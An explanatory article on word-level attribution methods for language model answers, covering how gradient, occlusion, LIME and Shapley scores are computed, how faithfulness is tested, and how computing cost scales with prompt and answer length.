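# Word-level explanations of language model answers: what they cost and how far they match human reasoning

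## What a word-level explanation is and how its scores are computed

A word-level explanation gives each word in a language model's prompt a score for how much it influenced the answer. Software usually shows the scores as a heat map, with the most influential words in the strongest colour. Researchers also call the technique token attribution, feature attribution or saliency. They use it to find the passage of a long document that an answer is based on, to catch a model that reached the right answer from the wrong cue, and to look for signs that an answer has no basis in the prompt.

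Most of the methods predate chatbots. Lloyd Shapley published the game-theory sharing rule behind one family of them in 1953, and researchers worked out most of the others between 2008 and 2017 to find out which pixels or words had led a classifier to its label. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, whereas a language model writes text of any length. The methods have drawn two complaints when applied to language models: that the scores take too much computation when answers are long, and that the high-scoring words do not fit how people reason about an answer. Whether either complaint holds depends heavily on which scores one computes, for which part of the answer, and on what one means by "fit".

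### From text to a single number

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) gave several small models a prompt that began with "Passage", and every model split that word in two. The difference between words and tokens hardly matters for short prompts made of common words. A lookup table turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the rest of the computation is arithmetic on those lists. One run of this arithmetic over a text is a forward pass. It gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling rule picks one, the system appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the rule picks a special end-of-sequence token.

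To explain an answer, one first has to turn it into a number that can go up and down. The usual way is to store the finished answer, feed it back into the model behind the prompt, and read off the probability of each token that actually occurred. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the tokens of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position $t$. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

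$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a joint probability of about 7 in 10 billion but a log-probability of about −21.

The *target* is the part of the output being explained, reduced to one number in this way. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the sum run over any chosen span, such as the whole response, only the final answer, or both the reasoning and the answer when a model writes reasoning tokens first. The *sources* are the pieces of the prompt that receive *attribution scores*. A positive score means that the source raises the target, and a negative score means that it lowers it. The sign is useful in one of the paper's examples, where a passage names both a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton, and the question is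 about the author of the play. Both names influence the answer, but one may raise the target while the other lowers it.

This target depends on the answer's wording rather than its meaning, a limitation that more computing cannot remove. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*, give the example of a model that could express the same judgement as "it is a positive review" or as "the audience thinks the movie is great". If a change to the prompt moves probability from the phrasing being scored to the other, the target falls and the explanation shows an influence, even though the judgement has not changed.

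### One score per word, or one score per pair of words

People use "word-level explanation" to mean either a *vector* or a *matrix* of scores, and it is easy to confuse the two when discussing how much computation an explanation takes. A vector has one score per prompt word for the whole answer. A matrix has one score for each pair of a prompt word and an answer word. For a prompt of 1,000 words and an answer of 500, the vector holds 1,000 numbers and the matrix 500,000.

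Papers differ on whether the scores form a vector or a matrix. Liang and colleagues add up the log-probabilities before attributing anything, so they compute a vector directly. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, hold that a model that writes token by token needs a separate attribution at each output position, which gives a matrix. Wu and colleagues start with a matrix, in which $a_{n,m}$ is the influence of prompt word $n$ on answer word $m$, and then merge each row into a single score $a_n$.

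A matrix shows more than a vector, which would combine the scores for different parts of the reply. In an example from *Usable XAI*, a user asks who was president of France in 1250, and the model replies that there was no president in France in 1250. The opening words of the reply depend mostly on "Who" and "president" in the prompt, the middle on "France" and "1250", and the end on "1250" again.

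Wu and colleagues warn that scores for different answer words are not directly comparable, since answer words such as "the" and "is" often have much larger scores than nouns and verbs. Before merging the rows, they rescale the scores for each answer word so that the largest is 10 and set every score of 2 or below to zero. They then combine the remaining scores with a formula that measures how densely a prompt word's influence is spread over the answer. They chose the values 10 and 2, and other values would give a different vector.

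When the target is the summed log-probability, the score for the sum equals the sum of the scores for its parts under occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values, all defined below. Adding up each row of the matrix therefore gives the same vector as scoring the sum directly, so anyone who wants only the vector can skip the matrix. The gradient norm is an exception, because the length of a sum of gradients is generally not the sum of their lengths.

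### The formulas

Four methods cover most practical use, and two of them need only a single set of gradients. A backward pass computes these gradients by working back through the arithmetic of a forward pass to find the slope of the target $F$ with respect to each number in each embedding. For prompt token $i$, with embedding $e_i$, these slopes form the gradient $\partial F / \partial e_i$, a list as long as the embedding.

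**Gradient saliency** takes the length of that list:

$$a_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2$$

To compute this score, one runs the model forward over the prompt and answer, then backward from the target to get the gradient for each token's embedding. The token's score is the length of that gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A large score means that a tiny change to the embedding can change the target a lot. Because a length is never negative, the score can't show whether a token supports or opposes the target.

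**Gradient times input** multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i} \cdot e_i$$

The result can be positive or negative. It estimates how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant.

**Integrated gradients** drops that assumption. It needs a reference input $e'$, some blank version of the prompt, and it averages the slopes along the straight line from the blank version to the real one:

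$$a_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}\bigl(e' + \alpha (e - e')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

In practice, one divides the line into steps, runs the model forward and backward at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the real and blank embeddings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives 20 to 300 as the usual number of steps. The extra runs make the scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the target on the real prompt and the target on the blank one, a property Sarpong and Commey call completeness. The match is exact in theory and approximate with a finite number of steps. Gradient times input is the crudest version of this calculation, with a single step and a reference of all zeros.

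**Occlusion**, or leave-one-out, does without slopes. One takes a word away, runs the model again on the same stored answer, and records the fall:

$$a_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without word $i$. Since $F$ is a logarithm, the score is the log of how many times more probable the answer is with the word than without it. Wu and colleagues use the same idea with probabilities instead of logarithms. Occlusion doesn't need access to the inside of the model, so it can be used when a company sells access to a model but not to its gradients. However, the output being scored has to change when words are removed. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) applied occlusion to ChatGPT on film reviews. ChatGPT wrote out each prediction as a label and a confidence figure, and they found these predictions too coarse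 to compute meaningful scores from.

Two further methods remove several words at a time, in order to catch effects that words have jointly. LIME makes many copies of the prompt with random sets of words missing, records the target for each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The fitted coefficients $\phi_i$ are the scores. Shapley values treat the words as players who join a team one after another. Let $v(S)$ be the target when only the words in the set $S$ are present. The score of word $i$ is the average amount by which its arrival changes the target, over all the orders in which the $d$ words could arrive:

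$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ words, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. Nobody evaluates this sum in full for a prompt of realistic length. KernelSHAP, the best-known approximation, fits the same linear formula as LIME to a sample of word sets, but weights the sets so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the sample contained every possible set.

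### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the prompt is "Capital of France?" and the answer is "Paris.", treated as two tokens, "Paris" and the full stop. All the numbers here are invented. Given the whole prompt, the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.80 and then the full stop a probability of 0.90, so the target is $\log 0.80 + \log 0.90 = -0.33$.

For occlusion, delete each word in turn and read the two probabilities again.

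| Deleted word | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of the full stop | Score for "Paris" | Score for the full stop | Score for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| of | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| France | 0.02 | 0.90 | 3.69 | 0.00 | 3.69 |
| ? | 0.84 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

For example, the score of "France" for "Paris" is $\log(0.80/0.02) = \log 40 = 3.69$. The two middle columns of scores are the matrix, and the last column is the vector. The question mark slightly lowers the probability of "Paris" and clearly raises that of the full stop, but the vector doesn't show these effects separately.

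It also shows how normalising can inflate a small influence. If we divide the scores for each answer token by the largest among them and then average, a simplified form of the recipe in *Usable XAI*, "France" scores 0.50 and the question mark 0.49. An almost trivial influence on punctuation now counts almost as much as the country name's influence on the city name, because the rescaling gave both answer tokens equal weight. Adding up log-probabilities avoids this but lets any answer token whose log-probability changes a lot dominate the total.

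For the gradient methods, suppose that each embedding has only two numbers in it.

| Word | Embedding | Gradient of the target | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | (0.5, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.0) | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| of | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| France | (0.9, −0.4) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| ? | (−0.6, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 | −0.36 |

For "France", gradient times input is $0.9 \times 1.5 + (-0.4) \times (-0.5) = 1.55$. All three methods rank "France" first and "Capital" second. They differ on the question mark, which supports the answer by 0.36 under occlusion and opposes it by 0.36 under gradient times input. Both calculations are correct, but they make different comparisons. Occlusion compares the prompt with a shorter one that lacks the question mark. Gradient times input compares it, by extrapolation, with a prompt in which the question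 mark's embedding is all zeros, which is not the embedding of any token.

### Where the methods disagree, and why

This kind of disagreement is also common on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Four causes account for much of the disagreement.

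Redundancy is the easiest to see. Suppose a film review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and the model labels it negative. Either word would be enough for that label, so deleting only one doesn't change it. Occlusion therefore gives both words a score of zero, and the heat map shows no basis for the label. Other words, such as "not" and "good", work only as a pair. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the simplest formulas are $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ for the redundant words and $x_1 x_2$ for the pair. Sarpong and Commey work through the second formula for integrated gradients and Shapley values, and the remaining entries follow from the definitions.

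| Method | Either word is enough | Only the pair is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients, from a reference with neither word | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley values, same reference | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

In both cases, adding the two words moves the output from 0 to 1, so their scores should sum to 1. The scores from occlusion and gradient times input sum to 0 in one case and 2 in the other. The other two methods get the total right, but they score the words ½ and ½ in both cases, so a reader cannot tell whether deleting one word would change nothing or reverse the verdict. Which pair of methods is better seems to depend on what the reader wants to do with the scores.

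The zeros for gradient times input in the first column are an example of *saturation*. When the model's confidence is already high, small changes to the input barely change its output, so every slope is close to zero, even for the words that made the confidence high. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\log(1 + e^z)$, which is nearly flat for very negative $z$. Judging by the slope at $z = -5$, increasing $z$ by 10 would raise the function by 0.07, but it actually rises by 5.

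It is less clear how much this matters in large language models. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) argue that natural language is too ambiguous for a general-purpose model to fit closely, which should keep the slopes away from zero. When models classified food recalls, the smallest and largest gradient values in a text averaged −1.05 and 1.04 for Llama 3-8B and −0.28 and 0.21 for Gemma-7B, but only −0.03 and 0.03 for the smaller Gemma-2B. This is decent evidence that gradients do not generally collapse in the two larger models. It doesn't rule out the problem with the redundant pair, since a text can have large slopes at some words and none at the two that matter.

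A different weakness of occlusion is that it produces text nobody would write. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) imagine a sentiment classifier that treats broken grammar as a sign of a negative review. It labels "It's a masterpiece." positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a .", which it labels negative, so the deleted word scores high whether or not it carried any sentiment. In a review that was already negative, broken grammar doesn't change the classifier's output, so every word scores low.

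Their alternative is to have a second language model suggest plausible words for the gap, and to average the classifier's output over them. On the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which the classifier RoBERTa correctly labelled negative, deletion gave "forced" little weight and resampling gave it a lot. When the second model replaced it with "warm" or "beautiful", the probability of a negative label fell below one in a thousand, while "cold" and "old" left it at 1. Averaged over each task's development set (labelled examples held back from training), the scores from resampling correlated with those from deletion at 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, at 0.52 for sentiment, and at only 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where breaking the grammar does the most damage. The correlations between resampling and gradient times input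 were close to zero on all three tasks. These figures show that the methods differ but don't establish that resampling is right, and Harbecke and Alt note that there is no general standard for deciding that.

The gap-filling problem is part of a wider one, which is that every score is a comparison with a reference that someone has to choose. Sarpong and Commey use the pair formula $x_1 x_2$ to show how much this choice can change the scores. Integrated gradients gives each word ½ if the reference contains neither word, but gives the first word 0 and the second 1 if the reference already contains the first. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and each set of scores is correct for its own reference.

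For language models, the candidate references include an embedding of zeros, a placeholder for unknown words, and the end-of-sequence token. Liang and colleagues replace every source token at once with the end-of-sequence token. Shilpika and colleagues instead average over every token in the vocabulary that could fill the position, weighted by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. With that reference, a word that is obvious from context scores about zero, even if it is central to the meaning, because removing it loses no information. The same word could score very high if it were replaced with an end-of-sequence token.

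A negative score here also means that some other token in that position would have made the answer more probable. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model read a short text labelled "Passage" and a question about the launch of the Cassini probe, and gave a garbled reply. The token "age" in "Passage" had a negative score, and the model assigned a high probability to "entence" in its place. With the label changed to "Sentence", or even "Passentence", the model gave a coherent reply with the right year, 1997. The test covers only one prompt and one very small model, but it is a rare case in which someone acted on a negative score and the answer improved.

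### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion test

When methods disagree, we can judge their explanations by two different standards. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what influenced the model. *Plausibility* is how well it agrees with what people would point to, or how far it convinces them. To measure plausibility, researchers collect *human rationales*, the words or sentences that a person marks as the grounds for an answer. MultiRC, a reading test that Wu and colleagues use, includes human rationales for every question, marking which sentences of a paragraph are relevant. An explanation can meet one standard and fail the other. If a model's answer depends on a stray comma, for example, a faithful explanation highlights the comma, which people would find implausible. An explanation that highlights the words a person would choose is then plausible but unfaithful. Researchers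 disagree about whether explanations should look human at all.

Tests of faithfulness are indirect because nobody has a list of the true influences inside a large model to compare the scores with. The most common is the *deletion test*. If the high-scoring words drove the answer, removing them should quickly make that answer much less probable. The tester ranks the words by score, masks the highest-ranked ones, and computes the probability of the same stored answer again, then repeats this with the next batch until every word is masked. The result is a falling curve, and a steep early drop counts in favour of the explanation.

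*RISE*, which takes its name from a 2018 paper by Petsiuk and colleagues, condenses the curve into the area beneath it. Let $F_k$ be the target after step $k$ of $K$. Rescaling so that the curve starts at 1 and ends at 0 gives

$$s_k = \frac{F_k - F_K}{F_0 - F_K}, \qquad \text{RISE} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{s_0 + s_K}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} s_k\right)$$

A smaller area is better. In the invented example, deleting "France", "Capital", the question mark and "of", in that order, might take the target from −0.33 to −4.02, −5.00, −5.60 and −6.00. The rescaled curve is then 1, 0.35, 0.18, 0.07, 0, and the area is 0.27. Deleting them in the reverse order might give −0.38, −0.75, −2.30 and −6.00. The curve then stays high until the last step, and the area is 0.77.

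RISE depends only on the ranking. *MAS* (magnitude aligned scoring) also uses the sizes of the scores. After each step, it compares the share of the target remaining with the share of the attribution remaining. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on image models, describes MAS as a check on whether the magnitudes, and not just the order, agree with the model's response. In the invented example, deleting "France" leaves 35 per cent of the target's range and 33 per cent of the occlusion scores, which is a close match. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the same four words in the same order would give the same RISE but a worse MAS, because 60 per cent of their total would remain after that deletion. As with RISE, a lower MAS is better in a deletion test. Some papers, such as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), on models that handle images and text, add the opposite procedure, which starts from a blank input and restores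 the top-ranked pieces first. In that test, higher is better.

Papers run the test differently, which affects the scores. Liang and colleagues mask tokens in 20 steps. The tests in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) mask whole sentences. Randl and colleagues mask a fifth of the text at each step, also run the test from the least important token upwards, and note when the predicted label changes. The task affects the scores even more. In Liang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, a simple perturbation method has a RISE of 0.09 when the prompt requires the model to look up two items and 0.50 when it requires eight. A RISE value therefore means little unless it is compared with others from the same task and the same masking.

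A prompt full of end-of-sequence tokens is at least as unnatural as "It's a .", so part of every fall in the curve may come from damage to the prompt and not from the lost information. The way of masking can also bias comparisons between methods. Huang and colleagues cite a finding by Pham and colleagues that some ways of removing words favour some evaluations. The scores in *DeltaTrace* divide up the change caused by masking with end-of-sequence tokens, and the test that ranks them masks with the same token. This is consistent, but it probably gives the method some advantage over rivals built on another reference.

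The deletion test handles redundancy better than occlusion does because its deletions accumulate. If an explanation ranks "awful" and "dreadful" at the top, the test removes both within two steps, and the curve drops. Occlusion scores both words at zero, so its ranking leaves them until late, and the curve stays high.

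## Why the cost grows with the length of the answer

Every attribution method needs extra runs of the model, and the model predicts an answer one token at a time, so explaining an answer of 500 tokens seems to take 500 times as much computing as explaining one token. A blog post, *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, makes this argument with the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens, and a reply of six. By the post's estimate, computing Shapley values for one token of the reply takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model. Explaining the whole reply means computing the values for "No", appending "No" to the question, computing the values for the comma, and so on. At 200 calls per token, the total is 1,200 calls.

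The calls do not always multiply with the number of answer tokens. With Shapley values, the same 200 runs are enough for all six tokens if one can run the model oneself. With gradients, the calls multiply only if each answer token gets its own explanation.

### Counting the passes

Wu and colleagues tabulate how many passes common methods need for a prompt of $N$ words and an answer of $M$ words. The table gives orders of growth, so it omits small additions such as the single pass on the intact prompt.

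| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | $N$ | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | $M$ |
| Integrated gradients with $S$ steps | $S$ | $S \times M$ |
| LIME with $K$ altered copies of the prompt | $K$ | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^N$ | 0 |

The answer length $M$ appears only in the backward column. The number of passes occlusion needs does not depend on $M$, because the model processes all the positions of a stored answer together and a single pass returns the log-probabilities of all $M$ tokens. Removing one prompt word and running one pass therefore gives that word's score for every answer token. In the invented example about the capital of France, four deletions produced the scores for both "Paris" and the full stop, and four would also have been enough for an answer of 500 tokens.

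A backward pass starts from a single number and computes its slope with respect to every embedding at once. Scoring each answer token separately therefore requires a new backward pass from each token's log-probability, or $M$ passes for an answer of $M$ tokens. Integrated gradients repeats all $M$ passes at each of its $S$ steps.

Occlusion fills in the matrix of scores with one forward pass per prompt word, while gradient methods use one backward pass per answer word. For a 50,000-token contract and a one-token answer, occlusion takes 50,000 forward passes and gradient times input takes one backward pass. For a ten-token request that produces a long essay, occlusion takes ten forward passes and per-token gradients take thousands of backward passes.

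LIME lets the user choose the number of copies $K$, but its linear formula has $N + 1$ unknown coefficients, so the fit needs at least $N + 1$ copies unless one assumes that most of the coefficients are zero. Exact Shapley values require the target for all $2^N$ subsets of the prompt, so in practice people estimate them by sampling. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which puts the words in a random order, adds them one by one to a blank prompt, and credits each word with the change in the target when it is added. One order takes about $N$ passes, and averaging over many orders gives an unbiased estimate. The number of passes again depends on the prompt and the number of samples, but not on $M$.

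### One backward pass for the whole answer

The $M$ backward passes are also avoidable when the reader wants only the vector of scores and not the matrix. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial e_i} \sum_{t=1}^{M} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \frac{\partial \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial e_i}$$

Computing the right-hand side term by term takes $M$ backward passes, while the left-hand side takes only one, from the sum of the log-probabilities. The same holds at every step of integrated gradients, so the number of backward passes falls from $S \times M$ to $S$.

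Wu and colleagues cannot use this shortcut because their method needs separate scores for each answer word to rescale them. Their table is correct for that method, but it overstates the computation required for anyone who needs only the summed target.

Much of the available software uses the sum. Miglani and colleagues describe Captum, an open-source library from Meta, whose target for a given answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) derives one vector of scores per output from the same sum, whichever attribution method is used. It also leaves out punctuation and formatting marks to reduce noise, which under occlusion would save one pass for each token left out.

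*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets the user click on any part of an answer and see a heat map over all the text before it. The program multiplies the loss of each token (its negative log-probability) by 1 if the user selected the token and by 0 if not, then makes a single gradient call. In one example, a developer is testing a prompt for recommending dishes, and the model suggests quiche to a customer who can't eat eggs. The developer clicks on the sentence with the recommendation, and the heat map strongly highlights a worked example in the prompt, where the line "You have to try it" follows an analysis of onion soup that mentions the customer's dislike of onions. The developer corrects the example, having found the mistake with one explanation of the whole sentence and no separate scores for its individual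 words.

Gradient methods need one backward pass for each part of the answer that is explained separately. An answer of 5,000 tokens might have 200 sentences. A single heat map for the whole answer takes one pass, a heat map for each sentence takes 200, and a heat map for each token takes 5,000.

There are two objections to the summed target. The first is that gradient saliency scores are lengths of gradients, so the scores for individual answer tokens don't generally sum to the score for the whole answer. If a prompt word has the gradient $(3, 0)$ for one answer token and $(-3, 1)$ for another, it scores 3 and about 3.2 for the tokens separately, but only 1 for the pair, because the gradients sum to $(0, 1)$. Sequence Salience takes the length after adding the gradients, so a word can look less important for a sentence than for one of the words in it.

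The other objection applies even to signed scores, which add up correctly. Miglani and colleagues give a model the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and score five pieces of it against the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." "Palm Coast" scores 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. No other piece affects golf or hiking as much, yet its three scores largely cancel, leaving −0.07, the smallest total of the five. A heat map for the three hobbies together would leave "Palm Coast" almost blank and highlight "lawyer", which has a total of 0.59.

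One prompt word may help some passages of an answer and hurt others, so a longer answer gives these effects more room to cancel out. I think this is a much stronger reason for splitting a long answer into a few spans, which keeps the computation low, than for computing 5,000 separate explanations, most of which nobody will read.

### A 1,000-token prompt with a 5,000-token answer

Generating an answer of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 steps. The software normally keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each step processes only one new token, and the total arithmetic is about the same as one forward pass over the full 6,000 tokens. We can therefore compare explanations by counting their forward passes, each of which roughly repeats the original arithmetic. A backward pass for attribution takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. In training it takes about twice as much, because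 training also needs gradients for the model's weights.

Checking the probability of an existing text is much faster than writing it, because time does not depend only on the number of operations. Suppose the model has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, and the graphics processor sustains 100 trillion operations per second and reads 2 trillion bytes per second. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a pass over 6,000 tokens takes 96 trillion operations, or about one second. Generating the answer takes about forty times as long, because the processor has to read all 16 billion bytes of weights again for each new token. Each read takes 8 milliseconds, which adds up to 40 seconds for the answer.

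The table uses these assumed speeds, with 50 steps for integrated gradients and 100 random orders for sampled Shapley values.

| Task | Forward passes | Backward passes | Arithmetic, relative to generating the answer | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer | | | 1 | 40 seconds |
| Gradient times input, summed target | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, summed target | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 seconds |
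| Occlusion of each prompt token | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| Gradient times input for each answer token | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 83 minutes |
| Occlusion of each prompt and answer token | about 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 100 minutes |
| Sampled Shapley values for the prompt | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| Integrated gradients for each answer token | 50 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 69 hours |

Exact Shapley values would take $2^{1000}$ passes, a number with 302 digits.

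The two entries for integrated gradients differ by a factor of 2,500, although the method, the prompt and the answer are the same. The paper on FlashTrace, a faster method designed for long reasoning, reports over 10 hours for integrated gradients on a 5,000-token generation, which is much closer to the per-token figure than to the summed one. Such a time is for 5,000 explanations, one per token, rather than a single explanation of the whole answer.

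Occlusion takes 6,000 passes when generated tokens also count as sources. People include them to see how later parts of an answer depend on earlier parts, which a heat map of the prompt alone can't show. Every answer token except the last, which has nothing after it to influence, then needs its own deletion, so the number of passes grows with $M$. Gradient methods produce these extra scores without extra passes, because a backward pass returns a slope for every earlier embedding, including those of generated tokens.

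Longer answers make each pass longer, even where the number of passes doesn't depend on the answer. If the answer grows from 500 tokens to 5,000, each pass grows from 1,500 tokens to 6,000. Occluding the prompt then takes 4 times as much compute. Per-token gradients take 40 times as much, because the number of passes also grows tenfold. At both lengths, occluding the prompt takes about 1,000 times as much compute as generating the answer.

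### What pass counts leave out

The estimate of one second per pass leaves out attention, the part of the model in which each token draws on the tokens before it. The number of operations for attention grows with the number of pairs of tokens, and so with the square of the text's length. In a model with 36 layers that represents each token by 4,096 numbers, a pass over 6,000 tokens takes about 11 trillion operations for attention and 96 trillion for everything else. At 60,000 tokens, attention takes about 1,060 trillion and everything else 960 trillion. A pass over the longer text, which has ten times as many tokens, therefore takes about 19 times as many operations.

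Some of the work in the table is unnecessary. Most language models read from left to right, so removing a token doesn't change the computation for the tokens before it, and the software can reuse those results. When the sources are in the prompt, reuse saves only 8 per cent, because the average prompt token has about 500 tokens before it and 5,500 after it. When answer tokens are sources too, reuse cuts the 6,000 passes to the equivalent of about 3,000. Per-token gradients allow a similar saving. Nothing after an answer token can affect its probability, so a backward pass can skip those later positions and cover 3,500 tokens on average instead of 6,000. Integrated gradients with a summed target gets no such saving, because each step changes all the embeddings at once.

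Memory can be the tighter limit for gradient methods. A forward pass alone can discard each layer's results once it has computed the next layer, but a backward pass reuses them, so the software has to store them for every layer and token. If it also stores the full table of attention weights for 6,000 tokens, it keeps 36 million entries for each of, say, 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) in each of 36 layers. At two bytes per entry, that takes 83 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an A100, the graphics processor used in most of the published timings. For per-token gradients, the software must either keep the stored results in memory through all 5,000 backward passes or rerun the forward pass each time.

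Programmers avoid the large table by computing attention in small blocks and discarding each block after use. Liang and colleagues do this in both the forward and reverse passes, and they recompute the other intermediate results one layer at a time during the reverse pass. The extra memory they need grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the arithmetic for attention still grows with the square of that length. Recomputing the results saves memory but takes some extra time.

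The prompts in an occlusion run don't depend on one another, so a processor can run 8 or 16 of them through the model at once. This is called batching, and it saves the most time when the model has to generate text. During generation, the processor spends most of its time reading the model's weights, and it can read them once for a whole batch. Batching saves little time when the model only processes the prompts, because a single pass over 6,000 tokens already keeps the processor busy.

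### When the interface hides the probabilities

So far I have assumed that one can run the model on any text and read every probability, but people who use a model through a company's interface often can't. They also have no access to gradients, so they can only use methods that alter the prompt. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* reports that GPT-5 and Claude return no log-probabilities, and that GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the few most likely tokens. These restrictions apply to models of the GPT-5 generation, and providers can change them with any release, so it's worth checking the current documentation before choosing a method.

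A short list of likely tokens can omit the probability needed for the score, which is that of the stored token after the deletion. In the invented example, deleting "France" cut the probability of "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.02. At 0.02, "Paris" may no longer be among the top five tokens, in which case the list can't be used to measure the influence of "France", the largest in the prompt.

The interface also has to accept the stored answer as input and return probabilities for its tokens. If it returns probabilities only for the next token the model generates, the user has to make one call per answer token for every altered prompt, each time supplying the answer up to that point. The worked example would then take 1,000 × 5,000, or 5 million, calls, so the multiplication in the blog post is right in this case.

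If the interface returns only text, the user has to have the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and measure how much it differs from the original. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) proposes several measures. One is BERTScore, which compares the two texts using word representations from a smaller language model. Another is the log-odds that the new answer follows from the original, as estimated by a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When all the probabilities are available, the same paper uses the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens. This ranks the prompt words in the same order as the sum of log-probabilities, because the average only divides that sum by the fixed number of tokens.

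Text measures need less access to the model than a log-probability target does. A good text measure should also barely change when the model only rewords the same judgement, whereas a log-probability target falls.

Methods that generate a new answer for each occluded token are slow. Occluding 1,000 prompt tokens means generating 1,000 answers, or 5 million tokens in total. This takes about as much computation as scoring the stored answer 1,000 times, but at 40 seconds per answer it takes 11 hours instead of 17 minutes. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware could generate 32 answers at a time and probably finish within an hour. Doing so would not reduce the bill for a customer who pays by the token. At hypothetical prices of \$2 per million prompt tokens and \$10 per million generated tokens, the original answer costs about 5 cents and the explanation costs \$52.

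Randomness can raise the cost. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model may give different outputs to the same input from one run to the next. A changed answer may therefore have nothing to do with the deleted word. The user can try to switch off random sampling, where the interface allows it, or generate several answers per altered prompt and average the similarities. Five answers per prompt would raise the cost to \$260.

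### Measured times

Published timings partly agree with this picture. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) report the best-known large figures in *TextGenSHAP*, for models that are now mainly of historical interest. They computed Shapley values for question answering over ten documents, using 100 random orders on one A100 GPU. A single explanation took 12.3 hours for T5-large and 20.3 hours for T5-XXL, which has about 11 billion parameters.

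The computation took 12.3 hours because of the number of altered prompts, not the length of the answers, which were short phrases such as "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" for the winner of the first Nobel Prize in Physics. If the ten documents held about 1,000 tokens in total, 100 orders would mean about 100,000 altered prompts, or one every 0.44 seconds.

Enouen and colleagues had the model write a new answer for each altered prompt because they wanted to credit words for whichever answer came out. This can take a long time even when answers are short. They first reduced the number of altered prompts by scoring whole documents and then looking only inside the important ones, which brought the time down to 48.9 minutes for T5-large and 1.96 hours for T5-XXL in their fastest setting. They then stored the answers seen so far in a tree and checked in one step whether the model would produce one of them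 again, generating normally only if the answer was new. This cut the times to 10.0 minutes and 1.10 hours, so rewriting answers token by token had accounted for about four-fifths of the remaining time for T5-large.

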